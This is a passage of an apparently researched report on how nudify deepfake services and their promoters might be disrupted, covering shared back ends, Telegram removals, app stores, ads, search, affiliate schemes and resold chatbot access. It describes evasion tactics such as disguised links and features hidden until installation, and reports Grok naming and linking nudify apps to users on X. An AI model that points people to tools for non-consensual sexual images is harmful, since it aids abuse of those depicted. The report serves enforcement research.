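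Another possibility is that the bots share an owner. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten domains with slightly different spellings, all leading to websites with identical formats. Patane treats them as one service with several addresses, though they could also be counted as ten resellers of one supplier. The same question arises with a much larger network on the app stores. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday tools and loaded a hidden deepfake generator. Connections on that scale suggest a common back end, but Meta said it had banned "the operator", which suggests a single owner.

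A watermark or an error message is stronger evidence of reselling than a menu because it may come from the supplier's own software. A new feature that appears in several bots on the same day is stronger still, since imitators need time to copy it. Repeated wallet addresses, invoice wording and support accounts mostly show who receives the money, so they suggest a common owner. Investigators can record most of these signs without buying anything, because the bots show their prices and payment instructions before a sale. Proving that a bot is a reseller normally requires the supplier's customer records or evidence of payments between the two businesses, and getting these usually takes a court order or a cooperative witness.

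### Models that nobody can recall

Even if investigators identified and closed the main suppliers, customers could still turn to open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion, whose developers have published the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The developers have no user accounts to close, and users can run the models without any safety filter.

*The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes open-source face-swap models that have circulated since 2017, before today's image generators, and that support nearly 200 nudifying programs. Ding and Suresh write that when a host removes one code repository, others appear just as quickly, though they don't measure the speed. They also point out that the usual safeguards, such as blocking certain words in a request, assume that the user types a request. Many nudify tools need only a photo.

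In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied people who make these images without going through a business. Between January 27 and March 8, 2026, they collected posts from a board on the forum 4chan where users post photos of women and ask others to make fake nudes. They found 24,105 sexual images and videos and used a commercial detector to guess which model had made each one. The detector attributed about 42 percent of the fully generated images to the open-weight Stable Diffusion family and 66.5 percent of the videos to Wan, an open-weight Chinese video model.

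Deleting a model from its host site often doesn't stop people from downloading it either. Users of the board share small add-on files that adapt a general model to explicit material or to one person's face. A single archive, which keeps models that other sites have removed, held 98.7 percent of the explicit models the researchers found. The original hosts had deleted 63 percent of the archive's models at least once, but people could still download them.

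The archive looks like a choke point because it holds so much in one place. Closing it would make the add-ons harder to find, which could matter to newcomers. But people who already have the files would keep their copies, and any of them could start another archive. Cui and colleagues don't name the existing archive.

We can infer little from their percentages about the models behind paid bots. The producers on the board give their work away, so they have little reason to use a paid service. The detector's attributions are also estimates. The researchers left out the 2,363 images that altered only part of a real photo, the kind a typical nudify bot sells, because detectors often misclassify them as genuine.

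Open-weight models still limit the effect of closing a shared back end, because a reseller who loses his supplier can run a model himself. CIR's researchers reviewed public code that someone could use to build a nudify bot with little technical difficulty and no outside supplier. If every reseller could do this in an afternoon, back ends would be as easy to replace as bots.

Most resellers seem unlikely to start running a model themselves if their supplier closes. They would have to set up the model, match the quality their customers are used to and find computers to run it on. Cui and colleagues report that a popular image model needs a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and a popular video model needs 24, which they consider out of reach for many users. Resellers could rent the hardware, but then a cloud company could cut them off. They would probably find it easiest to buy from another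 nudify service, so closing one supplier would work better if its main competitors closed too.

The customers are even less likely to run a model themselves. On the 4chan board, most people requesting images lack the skill to make them and rely on a small group of producers. The busiest producer made 780 items in 41 days. The software was free that year and step-by-step guides were available, so the existence of a request board suggests that many people who want these images won't learn to make them.

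Closing a back end that supplies dozens of bots should therefore be more effective than deleting the bots one by one. The advantage depends on how many bots share a supplier and how long a reseller takes to replace a supplier, and nobody has measured either. It would be small if the typical back end serves three bots or if resellers keep a second supplier ready.

The developer of an open-weight model has the most control before releasing it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) calls for governments to set clear standards and for independent audits before and after a model's release. This could make future models less useful to abusers, but it can't change the models that people already have, which are good enough for nudify services. Precautions can also fail. Wan's developers reported filtering inappropriate material out of the training data, but users adapted the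 published model to make explicit videos.

### Telegram's removals and what came back

Telegram's terms forbid illegal pornography in public channels, groups and bots. In an April 2026 story by the news agency AFP, carried by GMA News, the company said the terms also strictly forbid sharing intimate images without consent, including pornographic deepfakes.

Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to Ancell (2026), in *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don’t use Telegram*, or about 119,000 a day. The company says its moderators removed nearly one million deepfake pornography posts that year, according to Digital Watch's *Millions use Telegram to create AI deepfake nudes as digital abuse escalates*. In April 2026, Telegram put the number of blocked groups and channels at nearly 12 million, NDTV reported. If that was the total for 2026 so far, the pace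 had hardly changed from 2025.

None of these figures is a count of nudify bots, and the largest covers every kind of violation. They are counts of removals, so if an owner keeps reopening a group and Telegram closes it five times in a month, the total rises by five. A record number of removals could mean that Telegram is enforcing its rules more strictly, that its bans don't last, or both.

Researchers who have studied removals mostly report that the services return quickly. Digital Watch reports at least 150 active channels offering AI-made nudes and says new ones appear immediately after removals. Antipov (2026), in *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов*, describes research by the analytics company Open Measures, which found that Telegram's purges made cybercriminals change their names but did not drive them off the platform. That research covers criminal sellers in general, so it is only indirect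 evidence about nudify bots.

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates online platforms, did the most detailed study. Its researchers searched Telegram, Google and Reddit for slang and known group names, then followed invitation links from each group to others. They chose eight Italian and eight Spanish groups and channels that shared sexual images without consent, and collected 2,788,751 messages from December 22, 2025 to February 10, 2026. The study lists this period as six weeks, but the dates span just over seven. To avoid storing abusive pictures, the researchers recorded only a digital fingerprint of each file, which let them spot the same image in different groups. They also examined 19 bots by hand.

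Telegram closed several of the groups during the study, but they reopened under the same names within hours. Some of the Italian groups closed and reopened more than once. AI Forensics told AFP that all the groups were active when it wrote its report, according to The Star's *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram* (2026).

Nudify bots were among the services that members most often advertised and asked for. Of the links from these groups to other parts of Telegram, 36 percent went to bots of some kind. Some of the links were disguised as ordinary web addresses, which AI Forensics thinks helps them get past moderators. Nudify bots accounted for 19 percent of the disguised links, and "AI girlfriend" bots, which generate imaginary partners, accounted for half.

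The total of 2.8 million messages is less informative than it sounds. Only 19,102 of them, under 1 percent, came from the Spanish groups. Members of the Italian groups often posted the same message many times in quick succession. The word "bot" appears 16,232 times, but that count includes mentions of bots for hacking phones and finding people's addresses.

The study also can't be used to estimate how often removals work, because AI Forensics included only groups that were actively sharing abusive images. A group that Telegram had closed for good before late December could not have been in the sample. CIR's review has the same bias toward survivors. Both are good evidence that some communities and services come back quickly, but they don't reliably show what usually happens after a removal.

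Several groups reopened within hours of being banned. How much of their audience they kept is unknown, because the study doesn't give each group's membership before and after it reopened. Outsiders would struggle to find out, since Telegram doesn't let them see full membership lists, but Telegram could easily publish the figure. If reopened groups got back only a tenth of their members, Telegram's bans would be doing more good than the quick returns suggest.

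Enforcement may also have made some of the abuse harder to see. Members of the large Italian groups posted relatively little material openly, less than earlier research had found in such groups, and instead invited one another into private chats. AI Forensics suspects that press scandals and police investigations caused this change, and warns against interpreting it as a decline in abuse.

Counts of the bots are too rough to show a trend. WIRED identified at least 50 in 2024, which together displayed more than four million monthly users, though that figure may count some people more than once. ISD found at least 36 in 2026. *Advarer mod nøgenbilleder på Telegram* (Martinsen, 2026) reports that the Danish organization Digitalt Ansvar also found 36 bots in September 2026 that could make nude images of real people without their consent. The three groups searched separately, so the number of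 bots may not have fallen since 2024, and the two counts of 36 probably match by chance. Researchers could still find dozens of bots after a year in which Telegram had blocked tens of millions of groups and channels.

ISD cites the 2024 WIRED investigation for a simpler explanation, that Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists pointed them out. If so, many bots may last for months because nobody has reported them, and their operators may rarely need the backup websites.

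Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into Telegram under the Online Safety Act in April 2026, according to AI Forensics' *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (2026). More than 80 organizations and experts then asked the European Commission to investigate too. AI Forensics says Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had responded to its study with accusations that didn't address the findings. Ofcom can legally require information from the companies it investigates, so it could ask Telegram how long nudify bots stay up, how many come back after removal and how many users follow them.

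## App stores, advertising and search

Customers have to find a nudify service again each time it comes back under a new name. Many look for it as they would any other software, through app stores, ads or search engines. Apple and Google ban nudify apps from their stores, and Meta bans ads for them. All three companies have removed many of these apps or ads, but researchers keep finding more.

### What a store listing leaves out

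Apple and Google review apps before listing them. A nudify tool usually passes review as a photo editor or a face-swap app, which puts one person's face on another person's body. Its listing advertises funny pictures of friends, as do the listings of harmless competitors. The apps differ in whether the developer has added a filter that refuses nude photos, which a listing doesn't show.

In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) searched both stores for "face swap" to find out how often the filter is missing, and collected 420 apps. They tested the 155 that worked and let a user supply both the face and the body. In each app, they tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of AI-generated pictures that varied by sex and skin tone. All four swaps succeeded in 109 apps (70 percent). Thirty apps blocked all four, and 16 blocked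 only some.

The researchers then looked for warning signs that a store could spot without testing the apps. None of the 155 listings mentioned making nude images. An app's popularity, terms of service and privacy policy didn't help predict whether it would block a nude swap. For example, the 38 apps whose terms required the consent of the person pictured were no more likely than the others to block one.

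A store that wants to catch these apps therefore has to test them, which requires uploading nude pictures. Daffalla and colleagues think doubts about whether this is legal may hold the stores back, and they ask lawmakers to protect testers who use AI-made nudes. Cost is a smaller problem, since the apps that charged for face swapping cost $5 to $8 on average.

Testing an app only once, before listing it, wouldn't be enough, though. Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies discussed face data, 81 processed it on remote servers, so a developer could probably remove a filter later without submitting a new version to the store. Some developers also hide the nudify feature until the user has installed the app, as *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports of the network that WIRED exposed.

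Apple's store did worse in the audit. Eighty percent of its apps allowed all the nude swaps, compared with 59 percent of Google's. The researchers suggest that policy may explain the gap, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple has no specific rule like this. If so, the rule has a limited effect, since 41 of the 70 Android apps still failed.

A missing filter doesn't prove that a developer wants customers to make fake nudes. Zeng told Indicator that the underlying models weren't designed to prevent this use, and that neither the developers nor the stores were taking the necessary precautions. Many of these apps are probably careless products rather than abusive AI services in the strict sense, and a store can deal with them by requiring a filter.

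### The removals of 2026

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a US nonprofit, published *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the first of three reports on the stores. Its researchers searched for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", added apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested them on pictures of women who don't exist. They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's App Store that could undress a woman fully or partly, or 64 different apps, since 38 were in both stores. Apple said it had removed 28, though the researchers counted 27, and Google removed 31. The developer of one dress-up app released a stricter Android version before the report came out.

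In April the Tech Transparency Project published a second report, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*. The researchers searched each store for seven terms from new accounts and tested the top ten results for each. Eighteen of the 46 apps that came up in Apple's store could show a woman nude or scantily clad, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. Apple itself sells the ads in its store, and ads for nudify apps appeared first in three of the seven searches there. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine more such apps, and Google's to two. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google seven.

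April's results do not establish that January's apps had come back. Four of the apps in the Google Play results and ads had been in the January report, but the three that the researchers could retest no longer produced nudes. They would still put a woman in a bikini, which the researchers consider a breach of Google's rules. It is unclear whether Google had removed these apps in the meantime and readmitted them. The other apps found in April were new to the researchers, but many could have been in the stores all along, because the researchers had also added broader search terms, such as "face swap" and "deepfake".

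Indicator reported in early June that Apple and Google had removed 43 apps it had flagged, apparently in connection with its story on the face-swap audit. By coincidence, 43 listings had also disappeared before Daffalla and colleagues could test them. Those were about a tenth of all the apps collected, and some may only have moved to another address in the store. Apps leave the stores for many reasons, so any count of removals includes some that would have left anyway.

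In March, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores by searching for common terms for them. In June the same searches returned none, and the analysts concluded that both companies had acted against apps openly marketed for undressing people.

Google had also restricted store searches for words such as "nudify", according to TechSpot. If it did so before June, the empty results in its store are partly due to that restriction. ISD's search terms would also have missed apps described in other terms, and ISD warns that keywords are a poor way to find those.

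San Francisco's lawyers found 13 such apps within weeks. In July, City Attorney David Chiu sent letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, all marketed mainly as face-swap tools. The letters were legal demands, although the headline of 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* suggests a court order. Chiu argued that the companies were aiding the sale of illegal deepfake pornography by hosting the apps and taking a share of the payments. TechSpot reported that he gave them 28 days and asked for recurring reviews to catch replacements. Google removed all five apps. Apple removed three, began closing their developers' accounts and warned the developers of four others, which leaves one of the eight unaccounted for.

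In October the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 nudify apps and could download dozens of them, with or without parental controls. The researchers also found that apps kept working on the test phones after the stores had removed them. Removing an app therefore stops new customers from getting it, but existing customers can keep using it unless the operator's back end also closes.

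The October report put the apps' downloads at 5.5 billion and their revenue at $3.9 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives the $3.9 billion as revenue for Apple and Google, but it is the apps' total revenue, of which the stores take up to 30 percent, or at most about $1.2 billion. Sherman, a campaigner, names Grok as one of the apps, so much of the total may come from general products that people mostly use for other things. The January total was 705 million downloads, and the increase since then reflects changes in which apps were counted more than growth in demand.

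Apple removed 19 more apps after WIRED's investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Removals that followed outsiders' reports in 2026 total about 150 listings across Apple's and Google's stores. Apple says it also rejects many such apps on its own, and Google had suspended hundreds, but each new group that searched the stores found more.

The evidence doesn't establish that removed apps return quickly, though it looks that way. Nobody has matched a removed app to a successor by its developer, payment account or back end. Each search also used different terms or a different test, so the later finds may be replacements or apps that earlier searches missed. To tell which, a researcher would have to run the same searches every month, test the results by hand and record who published each app. The stores already know which developers they have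 banned and could publish how many reappear.

### Ads as evidence, and ads that keep running

An operator that hides an app's abusive use in its store listing still has to tell customers about it. 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away* describes face-swap apps that look harmless in Apple's store and advertise their real use on platforms that Apple doesn't control. One Reddit ad promised that users could swap faces into videos from their "favorite website" and showed a page that closely resembled Pornhub. The audit found no warning sign in store listings, but it didn't look at ads. Reviewers could quickly distinguish careless developers from those selling abuse by checking how their apps are advertised elsewhere.

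Most counts of nudify ads cover Facebook and Instagram, where Meta's public ad library makes them easier to count. When Meta sued Crush AI's operator in June 2025, it also said it would detect nudify ads even when they contained no nudity, find copies of banned ads faster and share links to the services with other technology companies.

The ads continued, and ISD found that advertisers had posted identical ads for one nudify tool to British users more than 600 times between April and July 2025. Meta removed some of them for breaking its rules on spam and sexual exploitation, but others seem to have run for several months. The ads came from pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures, and some pages shared a name, so losing a page does the advertiser little harm. Copy-matching should catch repeated identical ads, but ISD gives no monthly figures to show whether Meta got better at catching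 them after June.

Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms after September 10, 2025, bringing its total for the year to more than 25,000. Even if the later count ran to the end of December, it averages more than 80 ads a day, compared with a little over 60 a day before September 10, so there is no sign that the ads declined after the lawsuit.

Indicator counted only the ads it found, so the rise may only mean that its reporters got better at searching. The count also treats an ad that Meta deletes within an hour the same as one that runs for months. If Meta removes ads faster and the advertiser replaces each one, the number of ads can rise while fewer people see them. Monthly views would show whether more people are seeing the ads, and Meta has that figure.

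### What cutting each route could achieve

ISD's breakdown of visits to the ten largest nudify websites is a rough test of what app stores, advertisers and search engines can do. The fourth column below is calculated from ISD's figures and excludes direct visits.

| Route to the site | Visits (millions) | Share of all visits | Share without direct visits | Who could cut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
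| Direct | 84.5 | 52.5% | | Registrars and registries |
| Search results | 40.3 | 25.0% | 52.7% | Search engines |
| Links on other websites | 26.0 | 16.1% | 34.0% | The linking sites and their hosts |
| Social networks | 5.8 | 3.6% | 7.6% | YouTube, X, Reddit, Meta and others |
| Display ads | 4.4 | 2.7% | 5.7% | Ad networks |

If search engines dropped all ten sites and nobody found another way in, the sites would at first lose a quarter of their visits. The loss would then grow, because fewer new customers would arrive and come back. If a man finds a site through Google, saves the address and returns nine times, his visits count as one from search and nine direct, but he would have made none of them if Google hadn't shown him the site. The same applies to visitors who first arrive through an ad. The shares in the third column therefore understate the importance of every route that brings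 in first-time customers.

The fourth column shows how large the long-run effect could be if every direct visitor had first come by one of the other routes, in the proportions listed. Search would then account for over half of the business, and ads and social networks together for about 13 percent. The real figures are probably somewhere between the two columns. SimilarWeb, whose estimates ISD used, doesn't separate first visits from later ones. Traffic firms also generally count a visit as direct when they can't see where it came from, which can include a click in a private chat. Some people search Google for a site's name every time they visit, so some search visits come from existing customers who could type the address instead.

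Social networks appear to be a minor source of visits to these ten websites, and those visits come from a few platforms. YouTube sent 1.82 million, more than twice as many as Facebook and Instagram together, and X sent 1.3 million. ISD found YouTube videos promoting particular nudify apps and offering discount codes, although YouTube forbids links to sexually explicit sites. Ads on Meta's platforms have received far more attention, but YouTube could do more to reduce visits to these sites by enforcing its existing rule.

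Another reason Meta's share may be too low is that many of the advertised tools also have phone apps, and people who tap an ad that leads to an app store never appear in a website's traffic. The ten largest sites may also need ads less than smaller sites do.

The breakdown also does not apply to a site that has just moved. It has few returning visitors, so people find it mainly through search results, links, ads or the operator's own messages. Search engines and social networks can therefore disrupt the site most in the weeks after a takedown, if someone tells them the new address.

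### Delisting by search engines

A search engine delists a site when it drops the site's pages from its results. The site stays online, and anyone with the address can still open it.

Nudify services were easy to find in 2026. ISD's analysts searched for them using simple terms on Google, Bing and Yahoo, and all three returned links to such tools on the first page. Many of the top results were articles that recommended particular apps and Telegram bots. Some of these articles ran on unrelated sites, including one about crochet. If a search engine delists a nudify site but leaves these articles in its results, people can still reach the service in two clicks, and the writers can update the link when the address changes.

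Because of these articles, some of the 26 million visits from other websites also began with a search. If all of them did, search engines would account for 41 percent of visits, not counting return visits by people who first found a site through search. That is the upper limit, because links also come from forums, other nudify sites and promoters whom operators pay for each customer.

ISD's analysts asked six AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. The analysts asked each chatbot only once, but the refusals suggest that a company can stop its chatbot from directing users to these apps when it decides to.

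There is little evidence on what delisting achieves. Google reported in 2024 that changes to its ranking had cut exposure to explicit images by more than 70 percent in searches for fake nudes of named people. That figure covers the images, not the tools that make them, and Google didn't say whether the people searching went elsewhere.

404 Media's *App Stores Push Users Toward Nudify Apps, New Research Shows* reports that in 2024 Google displayed promoted results for searches such as "undress apps", despite its own ad rules. In the winter of 2025–26, the ten largest sites received only 1,406 visits that ISD classes as paid, against 40.3 million from unpaid results. If that category means search ads, as seems likely, the ads were by then bringing these sites almost no visitors, either because enforcement had become stricter or because operators didn't need to pay for visits they got free.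 Without a count from 2024, the number of customers the ads used to bring is unknown.

Better evidence would be easy to collect if search engines published the dates on which they delist sites. SimilarWeb's estimates already separate search from other traffic, so a researcher could compare a site's visits before and after its delisting and check whether its rivals gained. The search engines would also have to delist the recommendation articles at the same time, or the comparison would mostly measure the effect of those articles.

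## Affiliate schemes and referral rewards

Even if search engines and ad platforms refuse to show a nudify service, it can still reach customers through people who recommend it to their followers. Operators give affiliates a share of the sales they bring in, and give ordinary users credits for more images when they bring in other people.

### Money for sales, credits for invitations

Someone who joins an affiliate scheme receives a link containing a personal code. When a visitor follows the link, tracking software records the code and credits the affiliate with any purchases. A discount code can do the same without a link, because the customer types it in when paying, so it is useful to an operator who keeps changing web addresses.

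ISD found dedicated affiliate or referral pages on at least 12 of the 181 sites it examined. The number of sites with such schemes is higher, because several others mentioned one only in a footer or policy page, and the automated search would have missed schemes run entirely through private messages.

A recruiting message from a Telegram group, published by AI Forensics, offered affiliates 40 percent of sales from a "photo to porn" bot. It required no upfront payment and promised earnings of $30 to $60 a day at first. To earn that, a recruit would need $75 to $150 in sales every day, or roughly 75 to 150 images at the usual starting price of about $1 each. The promised earnings are probably optimistic, since the message was meant to attract recruits.

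Credit schemes require less of participants. According to Jarvis, users of many Telegram bots get their own invitation links and earn credits, points or premium features when new people sign up through them. On TikTok, ISD found a few accounts whose owners said they would get free credits for every video they posted about a nudify tool. Three of the Spanish groups that AI Forensics studied instead required newcomers to share the invitation link in other channels before joining.

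Some bots also reward users whose pictures do well in a public gallery. This is worse than paying for links because it gives a user who might have kept a fake nude to himself a reason to publish it.

### Rebuilding an audience after a takedown

If the authorities seize the domain of a nudify site that has 200 affiliates, the operator still has the affiliates' names, codes and records of unpaid commissions, because these are stored in tracking software that often belongs to another company. The operator can then buy a new domain and use the software to point the affiliates' links to it.

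Affiliates' old posts now bring people to the new site if their links pass through the tracking company's address or a page the affiliate controls. Links that go straight to the seized address are dead, so the affiliate has to post again. Either way, the affiliates still have their followers, whom the operator could not have contacted himself.

The operator also needs very little cash, because he pays affiliates only when they bring in customers. If they bring him 300 customers in the first week who spend $10 each, he takes in $3,000 and owes $1,200 at a 40 percent commission. Ads announcing the new address would cost him money even if they brought in nobody. An operator who has just lost most of his income can therefore still afford a large sales force.

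Jarvis concludes that referrals help operators rebuild their audiences when a bot disappears. He found links that passed through outside pages before returning users to Telegram, and he notes that such pages can count clicks, credit the right promoter and switch visitors to another bot. His inference is reasonable given how the schemes work, but nobody has published a count of a service's customers before and after a takedown that shows how many returned through promoters.

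About a quarter of the disguised links that AI Forensics counted in the Telegram groups it studied were broken. A redirect is useful only while somebody keeps it up to date, and nobody had updated the broken ones.

When Telegram deletes a bot, users who have earned credits have a reason to look for its replacement, provided the operator has kept their balances. Personal links normally open only one bot, so they stop working when it is deleted, but users can get new ones from the replacement. Credits are worthless at any other service, whereas an affiliate who earns money can start promoting a competitor the same day. Closing a service permanently should therefore leave users with credits they can't spend and send many of the affiliates, with their followers, to its rivals.

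### One site's $2.6 million

The largest published figure for commissions is an operator's claim, reported by ISD, that its affiliate program has paid out more than $2.6 million, at up to 40 percent of revenue, with weekly payments in USDT, a stablecoin pegged to the dollar. Patane found the same figure at a prominent service, almost certainly the same one, but could not verify it. The operator has a reason to inflate the figure because it helps attract affiliates.

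If the claim is true and every affiliate earned the full 40 percent, customers referred by affiliates spent $6.5 million ($2.6 million divided by 0.4), and the operator kept $3.9 million before his other costs. Because 40 percent is the maximum rate, $6.5 million is the minimum for these sales. At an average commission of 25 percent, they would have been $10.4 million.

Neither report gives the period the payments cover, so the claim is hard to test. RTÉ reported an estimate of $2.6 million to $18.4 million in total revenue over six months for 18 nudify sites (the matching $2.6 million is a coincidence). One site is unlikely to have made $6.5 million through affiliates alone in six months, but it could have done so over two or three years.

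Illicit businesses do pay promoters sums this large. Qurium (2025), a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online attacks and fraud, reports that a network of scam call centers paid affiliates at least $11 million in 12 months for bringing in victims. An investigator who knew which wallets the nudify site's operator paid from could also check the site's claim against the public record of USDT transfers.

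Weekly payment also limits an affiliate's loss in a takedown to about a week's earnings, so he has less reason to refuse when the operator reopens the site and asks for his help. An affiliate who is paid monthly can lose a month's earnings and may not trust the operator again.

### Coordinated promotion on X

Patane traced about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated or fake, that promoted one prominent nudify service. They posted more than 74,000 times between April 2025 and February 2026, an average of fewer than two posts per account. The posts followed 16 templates. Typically, a post described the tool as "insane" or the wildest thing online and ended with a link and three hashtags. The ten busiest accounts in the last week of February had almost no followers, and their posts got little or no response.

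ISD collected posts on X from December 2025 to March 2026 and found 5,745 direct links to commercial nudify sites. Two sites accounted for 4,694 (82 percent) of them. One site had at least five coordinated accounts, which published more than 1,131 promotional posts, over 200 each. ISD also found 3,674 accounts that together posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, with many accounts posting identical text at the same moment. Spammers left messages like these under pictures that adult performers had posted, and in one case under pictures of a visibly underage girl.

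Tens of thousands of accounts used identical wording, which suggests that one person or company posted most of these ads using software. Thousands of separate affiliates would probably have written their own. The person or company could be the operator, a single affiliate or a spammer for hire. Five of the ten accounts that Patane examined followed the service's own X account and reposted from it, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Affiliate codes in the links would help to identify who was responsible, but neither report says whether the links contained any.

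Some spammers seem to work for hire. Patane found a network of Facebook pages, many with the same stock photo and phone number, that ran ads for four nudify services. If one of those services were deleted, the network would still have three customers.

Some affiliates promote several businesses. Patane found 54 public chats on the AI platform Blackbox.ai in which someone asked for articles that would rank well on Google, 22 of them promoting the nudify service from the X campaign. Some prompts requested articles about teen safety, and the resulting articles linked to the service. More than 80 percent of the chats also linked to one profile page, which advertised four AI companion or adult sites, so its owner could lose any one of these businesses and continue with the others. Promoters also planted PDF files full of nudify search terms on dozens of university and government sites, including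 Harvard Business School's.

Services got some recommendations without paying for them. Patane saw X users reply to images of undressed women by asking Grok which app had made the picture or which app was best, and Grok answered with names and links. Grok had refused to provide a list when ISD's analysts asked for one, so its answers apparently depended on where or how people asked.

The number of promotional posts is a poor guide to the number of customers. In ISD's sample, posts with video averaged 891 responses and those with only text averaged 21, while one post had more than 33,500. Established performers can reach far more people. In 2024, 404 Media reported that the most popular performer on Pornhub had promoted Clothoff, much as YouTubers present their sponsors, in a video with more than two million views. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports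 that the most popular nudify services often get customers through adult websites and content creators. The services it found advertising on Meta were typically smaller, with tens of thousands of visits a month.

### The leaked pharmacy records

If a few promoters bring in most of a service's customers, removing them could do more damage than deleting 45,000 empty accounts. Researchers know that a few promoters brought in most of the customers in an older trade, online pharmacies that advertised through spam, because rival programs hacked each other and leaked the records.

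*PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) analyzed the records of three such programs, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, which covered more than $185 million in sales between 2007 and 2010. The programs ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery of the drugs. Affiliates brought in buyers by sending spam or manipulating search results, and most earned 30 to 40 percent of each sale, much like affiliates of nudify sites today.

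The top 10 percent of affiliates brought in 75 to 90 percent of revenue. McCoy and colleagues calculated that disrupting the top three to ten affiliates would affect 25 to 40 percent of a program's revenue. The median affiliate made $292 a year at GlavMed and $428 at RX-Promotion, which were open to anyone, and $3,320 at SpamIt, which was invitation-only. The five most successful each made more than $1 million in their best 12 months.

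The programs accepted so many unproductive affiliates because failures cost them almost nothing. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, told Krebs on Security (2012) that the programs wanted good affiliates but let lots of people in because they "may not know who's good ahead of time".

Good affiliates also seem to have been hard to replace. By April 2010, affiliates who had joined before 2008 accounted for 69 percent of GlavMed's revenue and 54 percent of SpamIt's, while those who had joined since the start of 2009 accounted for less than 10 percent. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the newcomers had at most 16 months to make sales, but it doesn't suggest that a program could quickly recruit another top seller.

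RX-Promotion's accounts for seven months of 2010 list $3 million in affiliate commissions, about 26 times the $114,000 spent on domain names, which a seizure would take away. The program's owners kept about 16 percent of revenue as profit, so losing a few big affiliates could have put it in serious trouble. A nudify operator has no pills to buy or ship, so it probably keeps more of each sale and could better survive the same loss.

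Nobody knows whether sales of AI services are as concentrated as the pharmacy sales. The Blackbox.ai chats and the X campaign suggest that a few people produce much of the visible promotion, but there are no sales figures for either. Credit schemes may spread promotion among many more people, since any customer can invite friends. The pharmacy figures are a good reason to look for a small group of top promoters. The operators and the companies that make their tracking software hold the sales records that would identify those promoters.

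### Accounts, software and liability

Platforms have had little success removing promoters' accounts, partly because they haven't tried very hard. Indicator described the X network in June 2025 and ISD did so that October, but it was still running when Patane wrote about it in March 2026. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit that tracks the effects of automated systems, complained to X about nudify tools in July 2025 and said it had received no answer. X could catch most of the network's posts with filters for 16 templates, although the spammer would then write new ones.

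Deleting an account with real followers should hurt a promoter more, because the promoter can't easily replace the audience. The pharmacy records offer some support for this. SpamIt's orders fell from mid-2009, and McCoy and colleagues say one likely cause was the shutdown of large botnets, the networks of hijacked computers that some affiliates used to send spam. But orders also fell at GlavMed, whose affiliates relied mainly on search engines, so the shutdowns can't be the whole explanation.

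The remaining affiliates could also move to competitors. At least one large SpamIt affiliate moved to RX-Promotion during the decline, and top sellers used the threat of leaving to get higher commissions. Shutting down a service therefore frees its best promoters to work for competitors. Removing a promoter who works for four services hurts all four.

The companies that make tracking software could also close an operator's account. He could then lose his list of affiliates, the record of what he owed them and any links that passed through the company's address. He could switch to another product, and a Telegram bot can count its own referrals, so this is unlikely to be a choke point. Closing the account would work best in the same week as a domain seizure, when the operator most needs those links to lead to his new address.

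An affiliate account's records may be more useful to investigators than closing the account. The records should show who brought in the most sales and where the operator sent the money, the information that made the pharmacy study possible. If the company closes the account without keeping a copy, investigators lose their best chance of finding out whether a few promoters matter most, so they should first ask for a court order to preserve the data.

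Promoters' liability is mostly untested. The defendants in San Francisco's suit are alleged operators. The UK's new offense covers providing a nudification tool, and a court would have to decide whether only posting a link counts. English law also punishes people who encourage or assist a crime, so prosecutors could try charging an affiliate on that basis if the affiliate's customers make sexual deepfakes without consent.

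The threat of prosecution should work best on promoters with a public identity. A performer, or a YouTuber who shows his face, has a reputation and income from other work to lose, and is much easier to find than an operator behind a shell company. A warning letter might be enough to stop an affiliate who earns a few hundred dollars a year. An anonymous spammer running thousands of fake accounts has little to fear from prosecution or a warning letter.

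Users who earn credits for referrals are poor targets for legal action because each service could have thousands of them, and some are probably schoolchildren who sent friends a link to get a few free images.

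## Chatbots for crime and resold access to commercial models

When a nudify operator moves to a new address, affiliates can send customers there, and he can serve them immediately because his image model is still running. Sellers of chatbots for writing fraudulent emails or malicious software are often easier to shut down. Many of these chatbots are wrappers for a commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, and reach it through an account that the model company can monitor and close. Closing the account disables the chatbot at every address the seller uses.

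Model companies could be a choke point for criminal chatbots that resell access to their models. That depends on how easily a seller who loses an account can open another, steal one, or switch to an open-weight model that he runs himself.

### The first sellers

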